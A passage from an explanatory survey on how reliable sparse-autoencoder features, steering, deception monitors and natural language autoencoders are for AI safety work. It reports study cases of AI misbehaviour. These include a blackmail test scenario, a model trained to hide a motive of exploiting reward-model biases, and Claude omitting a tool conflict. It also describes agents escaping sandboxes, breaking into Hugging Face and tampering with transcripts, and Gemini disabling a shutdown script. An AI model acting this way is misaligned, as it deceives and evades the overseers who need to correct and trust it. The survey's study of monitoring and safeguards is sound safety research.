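The methods above mostly examine the texts that activate a feature or the tokens it promotes directly. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that this evidence can show what a feature seems to represent, but not how a change to it spreads through the rest of the model. Anthropic's team therefore examined which later features each feature influences, and ranked these connections by combining the weights that link two features with how often both are active in ordinary text.

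The two "green" features show why this can help. Both fire on the prompt "What is the color of grass?" and promote tokens related to green. Suppressing the first changed Claude's answer from green to red, but suppressing the second had no effect. The first connects to later features for naming colours, including one that makes the model say "green", while the second connects to features for the hexadecimal codes that programmers use for colours. The team therefore predicted that the second feature would matter when Claude was asked for the hex code for green. Suppressing it changed the answer to the code for blue. This example is convincing because the team used the connections to make a new prediction, and a test confirmed it.

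To see whether the approach generalises, the team collected ten groups of three to five features that look alike but include only one that steers a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The measure of success was

$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{position of the correct feature} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1},$$

which is 0 for a perfect guess and averages 0.5 for random ones.

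| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With five candidates, a normalised rank of 0.355 puts the correct feature at position 2.4 on average, compared with 3 by chance. Ten groups is also a very small sample. If Claude guessed at random, unaffected by the order of the candidates, its average over ten groups would typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.12, so even the best result is not clearly better than chance. Every group also contained exactly one feature that worked, whereas a developer searching a dictionary cannot assume there is one. The team describes the work as preliminary and the problem as far from solved.

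The most relevant example for safety involves desperation features. In a test scenario, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The team found several features with similar descriptions, but only one had connections suggesting that it represented experiencing desperation and acting on it. The others connected to features for merely discussing desperation. When the team amplified each feature, only the first made Claude resort to blackmail.

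A monitor built on one of the other features might therefore miss the state that leads to blackmail. The connections identified the right feature in this case, which covered only one behaviour in one scenario.

### Forecasting steering strength and side effects

Two studies from 2026 try to predict how a feature will steer before anyone intervenes. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, estimated how strongly each feature must be steered to make a model refuse more often. If $B(\alpha)$ is the share of 100 safety-related prompts that the model refuses at strength $\alpha$, the required strength is

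$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : B(\alpha) - B(0) \geq 0.10\}.$$

They compared it with how crowded the feature's decoder vector is, measured as its average cosine similarity to its 50 nearest neighbours. Steering along one vector also moves the residual stream along any vector at a small angle to it. If those neighbours also promote refusal, weaker steering should be enough to cause refusal.

Crowded features tended to need less steering strength. The rank correlation was strongest in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at −0.546 across 73 features. It was −0.288 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and −0.19 and −0.22 at the two layers tested in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, there was no correlation among the features that responded to steering. The method can sometimes help developers decide which features to try first, but it could not predict the required strength, so they would still have to test a range of strengths.

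The sample also makes the task easier than searching a whole dictionary, because Khan and colleagues started with the 300 features most associated with safety-related prompts, then dropped any that had little effect on the output. All the results concern refusal, and the keyword test used to count refusals detected only 57.5% of them. The team did not measure side effects, which could be worse for crowded features if steering them also activates their neighbours.

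Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured side effects for 300 features in each of four models. Duan added each feature's vector at the last token of many different texts and recorded the change $\Delta_i$ in the model's next-token scores on text $i$. Stability is how closely these changes line up with their average $\bar\Delta$ over $n$ texts:

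$$\text{stability} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\cos(\Delta_i, \bar\Delta)\right|$$

The second measure counts how many features in a later layer change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output. In GPT-2 small, more crowded features tended to disturb more later features relative to that effect, with a correlation of 0.466. If the same is true in the models Khan and colleagues studied, the features that are easiest to steer may also be the least precise.

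Duan trained a simple statistical model to predict both measures from properties such as crowding, typical activation and direct effect on output tokens. Duan then used the model to rank features it had not been trained on, and steered with groups of 25 to 32 "clean" and "messy" ones on new texts. Differences in bold are statistically significant by the study's main test. The side-effect figures are comparable only within a row.

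| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Side effects, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | **0.610 and 0.538** | **3.49 and 4.01** |
| Pythia 70M | **0.879 and 0.803** | 0.68 and 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 and 0.214 | **0.433 and 0.450** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 and 0.212 | **0.209 and 0.281** |

This test is sounder than most in this area because both the features and the texts were new. In Llama, the features predicted to be clean caused 26% fewer side effects for the same effect on the output. In Gemma, the reduction was only 4%, and the forecast failed for stability. Even the clean features in Llama had a stability of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the same push changed the output very differently from one text to another.

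Duan mostly used one small steering strength and did not check for lost abilities, such as the drop in mathematics scores when O'Brien and colleagues amplified refusal. In GPT-2, the clean group's advantage on side effects shrank when Duan doubled the strength. The best predictor also differed between models. Crowding was the best single predictor in GPT-2, while direct effect on output tokens best predicted side effects in Llama. When Duan switched to a Llama dictionary four times as large, the benefit moved from side effects to stability and depended on different predictors. Anyone who changes the model or enlarges the dictionary would therefore have to retest the forecast by steering with a new sample of features.

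## Why do occasional failures matter for safety, and how much testing would rule them out?

No filter that researchers have tried removes every feature that sometimes fails, so anyone who relies on features has to decide how many failures are acceptable for a given use. The average success rate is a poor guide to that decision. A control that works 99.9% of the time will fail about 10 times in 10,000 uses, and the chance that it never fails in those 10,000 uses is about 1 in 22,000. Ten failures wouldn't matter if they only let a writing assistant produce clumsy sentences, but ten missed attempts to sabotage a company's code could do more harm than the other 9,990 uses did good.

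The number of failures depends as much on the amount of use as on the failure rate. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this requirement would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A control that failed on one prompt in a million would fail about once a day in a model that answers a million prompts a day.

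### False alarms when the danger is rare

Suppose that a monitor catches 99% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. A million answers would then include 100 deceptive ones, of which the monitor catches 99. They would also include 999,900 honest answers, which set off 9,999 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

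$$\frac{99}{99 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.98\%.$$

Staff would have to investigate about 102 alarms to find each deceptive answer. Half of the alarms would be genuine only if the false alarm rate fell to about 1 in 10,000 with no loss of sensitivity.

A balanced test set hides this problem. If half of the test answers were deceptive, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be genuine. Overall accuracy hides it too, because the monitor classifies 99% of all answers correctly, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would classify 99.99% correctly. The monitor could still be useful, since a slower and more careful check could examine the 1% of answers that it flags. But because so few alarms are genuine, it is unsafe to act on an alarm alone, for instance by shutting the model down.

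### Failures that cluster

So far we have assumed that every use is equally likely to fail. Suppose instead that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and a control works on every ordinary prompt but fails on every dangerous one. It would work on 99.9% of prompts and give no protection against the dangerous ones.

Feature-based controls could plausibly come close to this pattern. Absorption made the "starts with S" feature miss "short" every time, and steering vectors generalised worst to prompts that changed the unsteered model's behaviour. Labels and thresholds also come mostly from ordinary text, which contains few examples of the behaviour safety teams worry about.

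Attackers make the clustering worse by searching for prompts on which a control fails. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, 300 attempts give them a 95% chance of at least one success, and they can then reuse the prompt that worked. The control's average performance on ordinary prompts is therefore a poor predictor of its performance against attackers.

Littlewood and Strigini describe a related difficulty, which is that software in general lacks the safety margin engineers can build into a bridge. They can design a bridge to carry more than it will ever need to, test it with a heavy load, and then trust it with a lighter one. Software usually fails on particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress becomes too great. Steering can fail in the same way, as it did when the three Qwen features that were each harmless alone together removed the content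 from a soup recipe.

### What easily found failures prove

A few failures can be too many, so Ronge and colleagues have some reason to worry about even a few easily detectable shortcomings. Their examples refute any claim of universal reliability but give no failure rate, because Ronge and colleagues do not report how many features they examined to find them. Three bad labels in a random sample of 30 would suggest a failure rate of 10%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 27%. Three in a random sample of 3,000 would suggest 0.1%, with an interval of about 0.02% to 0.3%.

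They write that their work shows "just how easy it is" to find examples that undermine the goals of the field. How much this implies depends on how they searched. Anyone with activation statistics for a dictionary can sort its features by how often they are active, and would find the hyperactive ones within minutes even if there were only six among the million features. The tennis feature is stronger evidence. It was the only candidate in its layer, so the researchers could not have picked it as the worst of several, although they may have tried other topics first.

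The closest they came to a complete count was to test every feature whose label mentions coffee on a list of coffee terms. All of these features fired on at least one token in the list, but this criterion was weak enough that even the "coff" feature met it.

Random samples are better evidence that failures are common. In one dictionary, 6.1% of high-scoring Gemma 2 features missed at least half of their test passages. This is only one kind of failure, but the rate is far too high for a developer to trust labels without checking them. Features could still be useful in safety work if the developer also used other safeguards.

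### Safeguards that fail together

Engineers call the use of several safeguards at once defence in depth. They often picture it as slices of Swiss cheese, where each slice has holes and an accident happens only if the holes line up. If two checks each miss 5% of dangerous outputs, and their misses are independent, both miss only

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%.$$

If two checks each miss 5% of outputs and they miss the same ones, the second check adds nothing. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once in one of every ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but in 10% of cases if their failures were perfectly correlated.

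Most pairs of checks will lie somewhere in between. Littlewood and Strigini explain one reason, which applies even to checks that different teams build separately. Some inputs are simply harder than others, so a miss by one check is a sign that the other will probably miss too. Let $m(x)$ be the chance that a check misses case $x$, and suppose that it is the same for both checks. Even if their errors on any particular case are independent, the share of cases that both miss is

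$$\mathbb{E}[m^2] = (\mathbb{E}[m])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(m).$$

The first term is the answer for fully independent checks, and the second grows with the difference between easy and hard cases. Suppose that each check misses 1% of the easy cases, which make up 90% of the total, and 41% of the hard ones. Each then misses 5% overall, but together they miss

$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.41^2 \approx 1.7\%,$$

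nearly seven times the 0.25% that independence would give. Almost all of these joint misses are hard cases.

Experiments in software engineering support this. Researchers had separate teams write versions of the same program, so that if one version failed, another might still work. Combining the versions made the program more reliable than a single version, but by much less than if they had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's *Modelling software design diversity* also reports clear evidence of some improvement but no agreement on how large it is.

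Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, including interpretability-based ones, against seven conditions under which they might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though with notable variation. One condition is developers' unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", meaning what they must give up to make a system safe. For example, steering Phi-3 Mini to refuse more harmful requests lowered its mathematics score, so a company under commercial pressure might switch off that steering and other safeguards with similar drawbacks. Testing the feature itself would not reveal this risk. The analysis is theoretical and does not measure how often techniques fail together.

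Adding a weak safeguard can therefore help more than adding a strong one. Suppose the first check misses 5% of dangerous outputs. If a second check misses only 2%, but the first check misses all of those too, 2% still go undetected. If the second check instead misses 20%, independently of the first, only 1% go undetected.

The best case for using imperfect features is that interpretability can be one layer in a set of defences, and Nanda (2025) makes a version of this case in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI could say whatever people wanted to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Nanda now thinks this reasoning held interpretability to a lower standard than other methods, overlooking its own deep problems, such as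 the errors in its best tools. Nanda expects that, without a breakthrough, neither interpretability nor tests of a model's inputs and outputs will give highly reliable protection against superintelligent systems, where "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Wiblin, a podcast host who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AIs are thinking.

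Nanda hopes for a "de-correlated signal", evidence that fails in different cases from the other evidence. Features could provide this in some combinations. For example, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning will miss a plan that the model never writes down, but a feature might still respond to it. However, two features from the same dictionary share its gaps, and a feature and a linear probe that read the same layer will both miss a concept that the model doesn't represent there.

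A developer can measure the overlap by collecting dangerous outputs that the first check missed and counting how many the second check catches. This takes many examples. If the first check misses 5%, the developer needs about 1,200 known dangerous outputs to collect 60 misses.

The developer must also decide how to combine alarms from different monitors. Suppose two monitors each have the error rates in the deception example and make independent errors. If the developer acts when either raises an alarm, the miss rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, but the false alarm rate nearly doubles, to 1.99%. If the developer acts only when both raise an alarm, the share of alarms that are genuine rises from about 1% to nearly 50%, but the pair misses about 2% of deceptive answers.

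### Is steering like a drug?

Ronge and colleagues would rather measure what features do than try to understand them fully, and they compare this approach to drug testing. Regulators ask a company for systematic tests on diverse groups of patients, records of benefits and side effects, and instructions that others can follow, but they do not ask it to explain how the drug affects every molecular pathway. By analogy, a developer should ask what steering with a feature does, and how predictably, before asking what the feature represents.

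Ronge and colleagues find some support for this in a footnote to *Scaling Monosemanticity*. A quick estimate of a feature's influence on the output predicted the effect of removing the feature much better than did the feature's activation, which is what labels describe.

Doctors have good reasons to put results before explanations. They prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons removed far more tissue than necessary from breast cancer patients because of a plausible theory that trials later refuted.

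The analogy also suggests how much testing society accepts for an ordinary product. The US drug regulator's guideline *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (FDA, 1995) covers drugs for long-term use against non-life-threatening conditions. It states that about 1,500 people are expected to take a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. It also states that trials of this size are not expected to characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000.

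Some harms therefore emerge only after approval. PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval* reports the results of a study that followed the 222 new drugs and biological treatments approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010. By 2017, the study had counted 123 safety events after approval: 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings and 59 safety communications. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers noted that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. *How safe are new drugs?* found that 22 of the 528 new substances approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009 (4.2%) later left the market.

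Problems are more common when regulators accept earlier evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* looked at 52 cancer drugs approved through a faster route. The FDA took safety action on 36 of them (69%), typically about two years after approval. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two were withdrawals.

This is tolerable in medicine because doctors report harms, regulators collect the reports, and a company can change the label or stop selling the drug. A deception monitor's mistakes are harder to learn from, because the deception it misses may go unnoticed. If the first serious failure could be catastrophic, finding it after release is too late.

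Each feature in a dictionary also needs separate testing, as each drug does, and a dictionary can have about a million features. Testing every feature in Llama Scope on 1,500 prompts would take about 1.6 billion runs, and a new model or dictionary would need its own tests. Testing only the features in use would avoid most of these runs, but would not help anyone who wants to search the whole dictionary.

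Drug regulators also consider mechanisms. The same FDA guideline calls for larger or longer trials when animal studies, related drugs or a drug's known behaviour in the body raise concerns. Understanding how something works helps testers decide where to look. For example, someone who knows about feature absorption would test a deception feature on fraud, flattery and sabotage separately. The drug analogy therefore supports measuring outcomes more strongly than it supports giving up on explanation.

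### The rule of three

One line in the FDA guideline says that 100 patients who take a drug for a year without a serious adverse event give reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is no more than 3%. The figure follows from a simple calculation. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution of

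$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three when they read reports of operations without complications. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from damage to a major blood vessel. The records were compatible with a risk as high as 4 in 1,000 for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest.

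The table shows how many trials are needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence. If one trial fails, the number needed rises by more than half.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |

The rule of three gives a worst-case bound on the risk, which is 6% after 50 clean trials. Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest $2/(5n)$ as an estimate of the actual risk after $n$ clean trials in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, which gives 0.8% for the same record. The estimate is more useful for comparing two methods, but a safety case should use the bound because it needs to rule out unacceptable failure rates. Quigley and colleagues also warn that multiplying several such bounds makes the result even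 more pessimistic, so a developer who combines safeguards this way would overstate the risk, provided the safeguards are independent.

The rule also holds only if the tester notices every failure. If an automatic judge recognises only a share $s$ of them, the bound rises to about $3/(sn)$. In the study by Khan and colleagues, a keyword test detected only 57.5% of refusals. A judge that detected the same share of failures would give a bound of about $5.2/n$.

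### The limits of a clean record

Littlewood and Strigini took this reasoning to the levels of reliability that aircraft need. They assumed that a program fails at an unknown constant rate, and that the tester begins with no useful knowledge of that rate. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability that the program will survive another $t$ hours is

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

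Setting $t = t_0$ gives a probability of one half, so 1,000 hours of testing without failure support only an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion hours without failure requires a billion hours of failure-free testing, which would take a single copy about 114,000 years.

AI developers have an advantage here because they can run huge numbers of prompts in parallel. Three million prompts without a failure would bound the failure rate at one in a million, and a large company could afford that many. But the bound holds only if the test prompts are drawn from the same distribution as actual use, which is harder to achieve. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability always depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. Testing on three million web passages would therefore provide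 little assurance about a model working as an agent inside a company, and even less about one under attack.

Other evidence can shorten the testing, but by less than one might hope. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a tester wants to be able to expect a million hours without failure, as a median, after only 1,000 hours of tests. The tester essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting. A good record with the same method provides only modest support. If a method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, and the tester began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

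$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

A team whose last five dictionaries had all passed a reliability test could therefore give the sixth a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

Finding and fixing failures brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults tend to show up first. In test data from a command and control system, the average time to the next failure grew 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a developer who replaces a bad feature or changes its steering strength can't assume that failure-free tests from before the change still apply.

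Littlewood and Strigini prefer to design the surrounding system so that it doesn't need extremely reliable software. They cite British guidelines for nuclear power, under which a safety analysis could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the software seemed. The plant's other protections had to provide any further safety required. A company could similarly assume, for instance, that a feature monitor misses at least 5% of dangerous outputs, whatever its test results.

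### A test with 60 features

These principles are enough to design a test of whether the features in a dictionary steer as their labels say. It could run as follows:

1. Draw 60 features at random from all those with labels, and keep every one in the results, including any that turn out to be awkward to test.
2. For each feature, draw 50 prompts from the kind of use the developer has in mind. Use a different random seed for each prompt, and avoid near-copies, since 50 versions of one question count as little more than one trial.
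3. Steer at four strengths that cover the range the developer wants to rely on, scaled to the length of the residual stream vector.
4. Before generating any text, write down what counts as the intended effect, as broken text and as a side effect. Count a run, meaning one feature on one prompt, as clean only if it passes at all four strengths.
5. Repeat everything with 60 random directions of matching length, and once without steering.

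The random directions, borrowed from the steering grid, show how often the judge reports an intended effect where there can't be one. Joshi and colleagues warn that, without a precisely defined target, even well-designed measures can validate structure no better than random. If a random direction passed the test for a "coffee" label as often as the coffee feature did, passing would be no evidence for the label.

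The test has 3,000 runs with real features and 12,000 steered texts. Suppose that every run is clean. It is tempting to apply the rule of three to all 3,000 and conclude that at most 0.1% of features are bad. But the runs are not 3,000 independent trials of the dictionary, because a feature with a wrong label is likely to fail on many of its prompts. The test sampled only 60 features, so the bound on the share of bad ones is

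$$1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 4.9\%.$$

In a dictionary collection the size of Llama Scope, that leaves room for about 51,000 bad features.

Even this bound holds only if 50 prompts are enough to expose a bad feature. If a bad feature fails on a share $r$ of prompts, the chance that it fails at least once in 50 prompts is $d = 1 - (1-r)^{50}$, and the bound rises to $4.9\%/d$.

| Share of prompts on which a bad feature fails | Chance that 50 prompts expose it | Upper bound on the share of bad features |
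|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.5% | 4.9% |
| 5% | 92.3% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 39.5% | 12.3% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 99.8% |

The last row means that even after 3,000 runs without a failure, nearly every feature in the dictionary could still fail once in 1,000 prompts. If a single feature passes 50 prompts without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 5.8%.

A developer who wants to trust a whole dictionary should spread the same 3,000 runs over more features. Testing 300 features on 10 prompts each would lower the bound on the share of features that fail 10% of the time from 4.9% to about 1.5%. A developer who needs only one feature should use all 3,000 runs to test it. If it never failed, the test would bound its failure rate at 0.1% for prompts like those tested.

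A perfect result is unlikely, given how often features have failed in random samples. If 30% of the features were bad enough to fail on most prompts, the first ten would include at least one bad feature 97% of the time. A developer can therefore start with a small sample and continue only if it contains no bad features. If the full test found three bad features among the 60, the estimated share of bad features would be 5%, with an interval from about 1% to 14%. Correcting those three labels and retesting the same 60 features would not lower the estimate for the rest of the dictionary. To show that the share had fallen, the developer would have to change the labelling method and then test a new random sample.

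## How reliable must features be for the safety work they now do?

Developers use models' internals in four kinds of safety work. Auditors form hypotheses about a model before its release, and investigators look for the causes of an incident. Monitors check a deployed model for signs of trouble, and steering changes its behaviour. An error rate that is harmless in an audit may be unacceptable in a monitor, because these uses differ in how much harm a failure does and in whether anyone would notice it.

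| Use | What a failure costs | What else could catch it | Where results must generalise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting hypotheses in an audit | Time lost on a false lead, or a missed problem | Other tests of the same model | Across features, to find problems nobody foresaw |
| Explaining an incident | A wrong diagnosis and a useless repair | Rerunning the case with changes, or searching the training data | To the unusual context of the incident |
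| Monitoring a deployed model | Missed harm, or too many false alarms | Monitors that miss different cases | Across contexts, for the few features in the monitor |
| Steering a deployed model | Side effects in ordinary conversations, or harm it fails to prevent | Tests of the output, if they measure the right damage | Across contexts and settings, for the features being steered |

An auditor who checks each lead can tolerate many bad labels. Finding one real problem among ten leads would still be a good result. But an auditor who reports that a model has no hidden problems is relying on every feature that did not activate, so the feature dictionary must have few gaps.

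### Describing activations in words

Anthropic has begun to use an audit tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), that has no dictionary of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced it. Like an SAE, an NLA compresses an activation vector and then rebuilds it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of text instead of a list of active features.

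An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training minimises the average error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\mathbf{h})}\left[\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(z) \rVert_2^2\right].$$

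The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, earning a higher reward when the reconstructor gets closer to the original vector. The team measured success as the share of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{h}}\lVert \mathbf{h} - \bar{\mathbf{h}} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation.

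This loss does not require the text to be true or even readable. The team first trained both models on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage, so that the verbaliser would start out writing plain English. That gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on what the words mean rather than on a private code between the two models.

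An SAE feature has the same label in every text where it fires, whether or not the label fits. The verbaliser avoids this problem by writing a new description for each activation, but the auditor must then trust the verbaliser on text unlike its training data.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, but the NLA descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions named the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever named any other foreign language.

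The team suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. It searched the training data and found such examples, so the diagnosis no longer depended on whether the NLA was reliable.

In another case, the team gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a tool rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it used the tool and then looked back at its own result. To check this, the team used attribution graphs, which estimate how SAE features influence a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem, and Claude attended more strongly to its own answer than to the tool's.

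The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where Claude gave the number. The team therefore concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. An auditor who only searched the descriptions for "deception" would have made a more serious accusation than the evidence supports.

The team also steered with edited descriptions. It changed words in a description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the residual stream. Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and making matching changes to related words altered the rhyme in a couplet only about half the time.

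A second steering experiment used a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Claude choose odd numbers more often than random steering did. This is better evidence than the rhyme experiment, because the edit did not mention odd numbers. However, Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

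### Does Claude know it is being tested?

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for cases where Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to recognise a test but did not write that it had. They drew 50 random tokens from each response and generated a description for each token. They flagged the transcript if a language model judged that any description showed awareness of a test.

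The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Claude never mentioned a test in its own text. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude for programming, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With a sample that small, the true rate for staff programming transcripts could be between about 0.5% and 14%, so a rate just above 5% on an evaluation is only weak evidence that the method flags that evaluation more often than staff use.

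The evidence from changing the conditions is stronger. Nobody can directly observe what Claude believes, but the team could make a test more or less obvious. Steering Claude towards the idea of being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations in that experiment, and steering it away lowered the measure on all six. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic did not raise the measure on any of 11 evaluations, though several of the drops were within the margin of error. The measure can therefore help compare two versions of a test, but a score of 20% does not mean that Claude suspects a test 20% of the time.

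The method can also miss test awareness that Claude states openly. On the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading Claude's words did. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and any mention of the test took up only a small part of a response. If the relevant passage takes up 50 tokens of a 5,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has only about a 40% chance of including any of it.

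### False statements and a test with a known answer

NLA descriptions often contain false claims about the model's input. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as the descriptions became more informative on other tests.

The errors follow a pattern that auditors can use. Claims about the general theme of a passage are right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description also tends to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but this effect is too noisy to show whether a particular claim is true. All of these checks concern claims about the text, which auditors can verify by reading it. Nobody knows whether the checks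 work equally well for claims about what the model is thinking, which matter most to auditors.

To compare tools on a problem with a known answer, the team used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to hide a motive. The model had first learned from invented documents about 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One bias was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal this. An AI agent then investigated the model, and succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models.

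Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing the model's training data, and the NLA also helped agents that could search all of it. SAEs did not reliably help in either case. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the biases. In an earlier study, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the invented documents and failed with one trained on other text. A fixed dictionary is therefore weak in an audit, because an auditor looking for an unforeseen problem cannot know which documents to train it on.

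The result is limited because the comparison involves only one model with one hidden motive. When agents could search only the pretraining text, which included the invented documents, they often found the answer almost immediately and the NLA gave no benefit. NLAs also did not significantly increase the number of individual biases found. The choice of layer mattered too, as an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model named specific biases but not the motive behind them. The team also added a grading rule that gave credit for evidence from inside the model, which is reasonable but favours tools that provide such evidence.

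### Explaining an incident

An investigator begins with one known failure, so a feature only has to work in the context where the model failed, not on millions of other prompts. But that context is likely to be unusual. The investigator also needs access to the model.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), they worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and from a message board the agents had used. METR's 91-page report does not contain the words "activation" or "interpretability". The investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them its own researchers could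 not either.

The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents had looked for ways to alter them. METR found successful small-scale tampering in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and could not rule out that it had missed more skilful tampering. Activations recorded at the time would have given investigators a second source of evidence, but they may not have been necessary to prevent the break-in. OpenAI reported that its existing monitor of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day earlier if it had been running.

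Sometimes the written record is also enough to explain a model's behaviour. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes how Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini always complied. They ended the investigation without examining the model's activations.

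The Gemini and Russian-language cases are both convincing because the researchers used their explanation to predict something they had not yet seen (a change in behaviour or a fault in the training data) and then found it. An investigation that relied on features could still work when the features are often wrong, if it checked its explanations in the same way.

### Monitoring with neurons and probes

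A deployed monitor has to work without a person checking each result. NLAs take too much compute for routine monitoring. They generate about 500 tokens to describe a single activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million. Reading a neuron or a probe takes almost no extra compute, because the model has already computed the neuron's value and a probe needs only a simple calculation on the model's activations.

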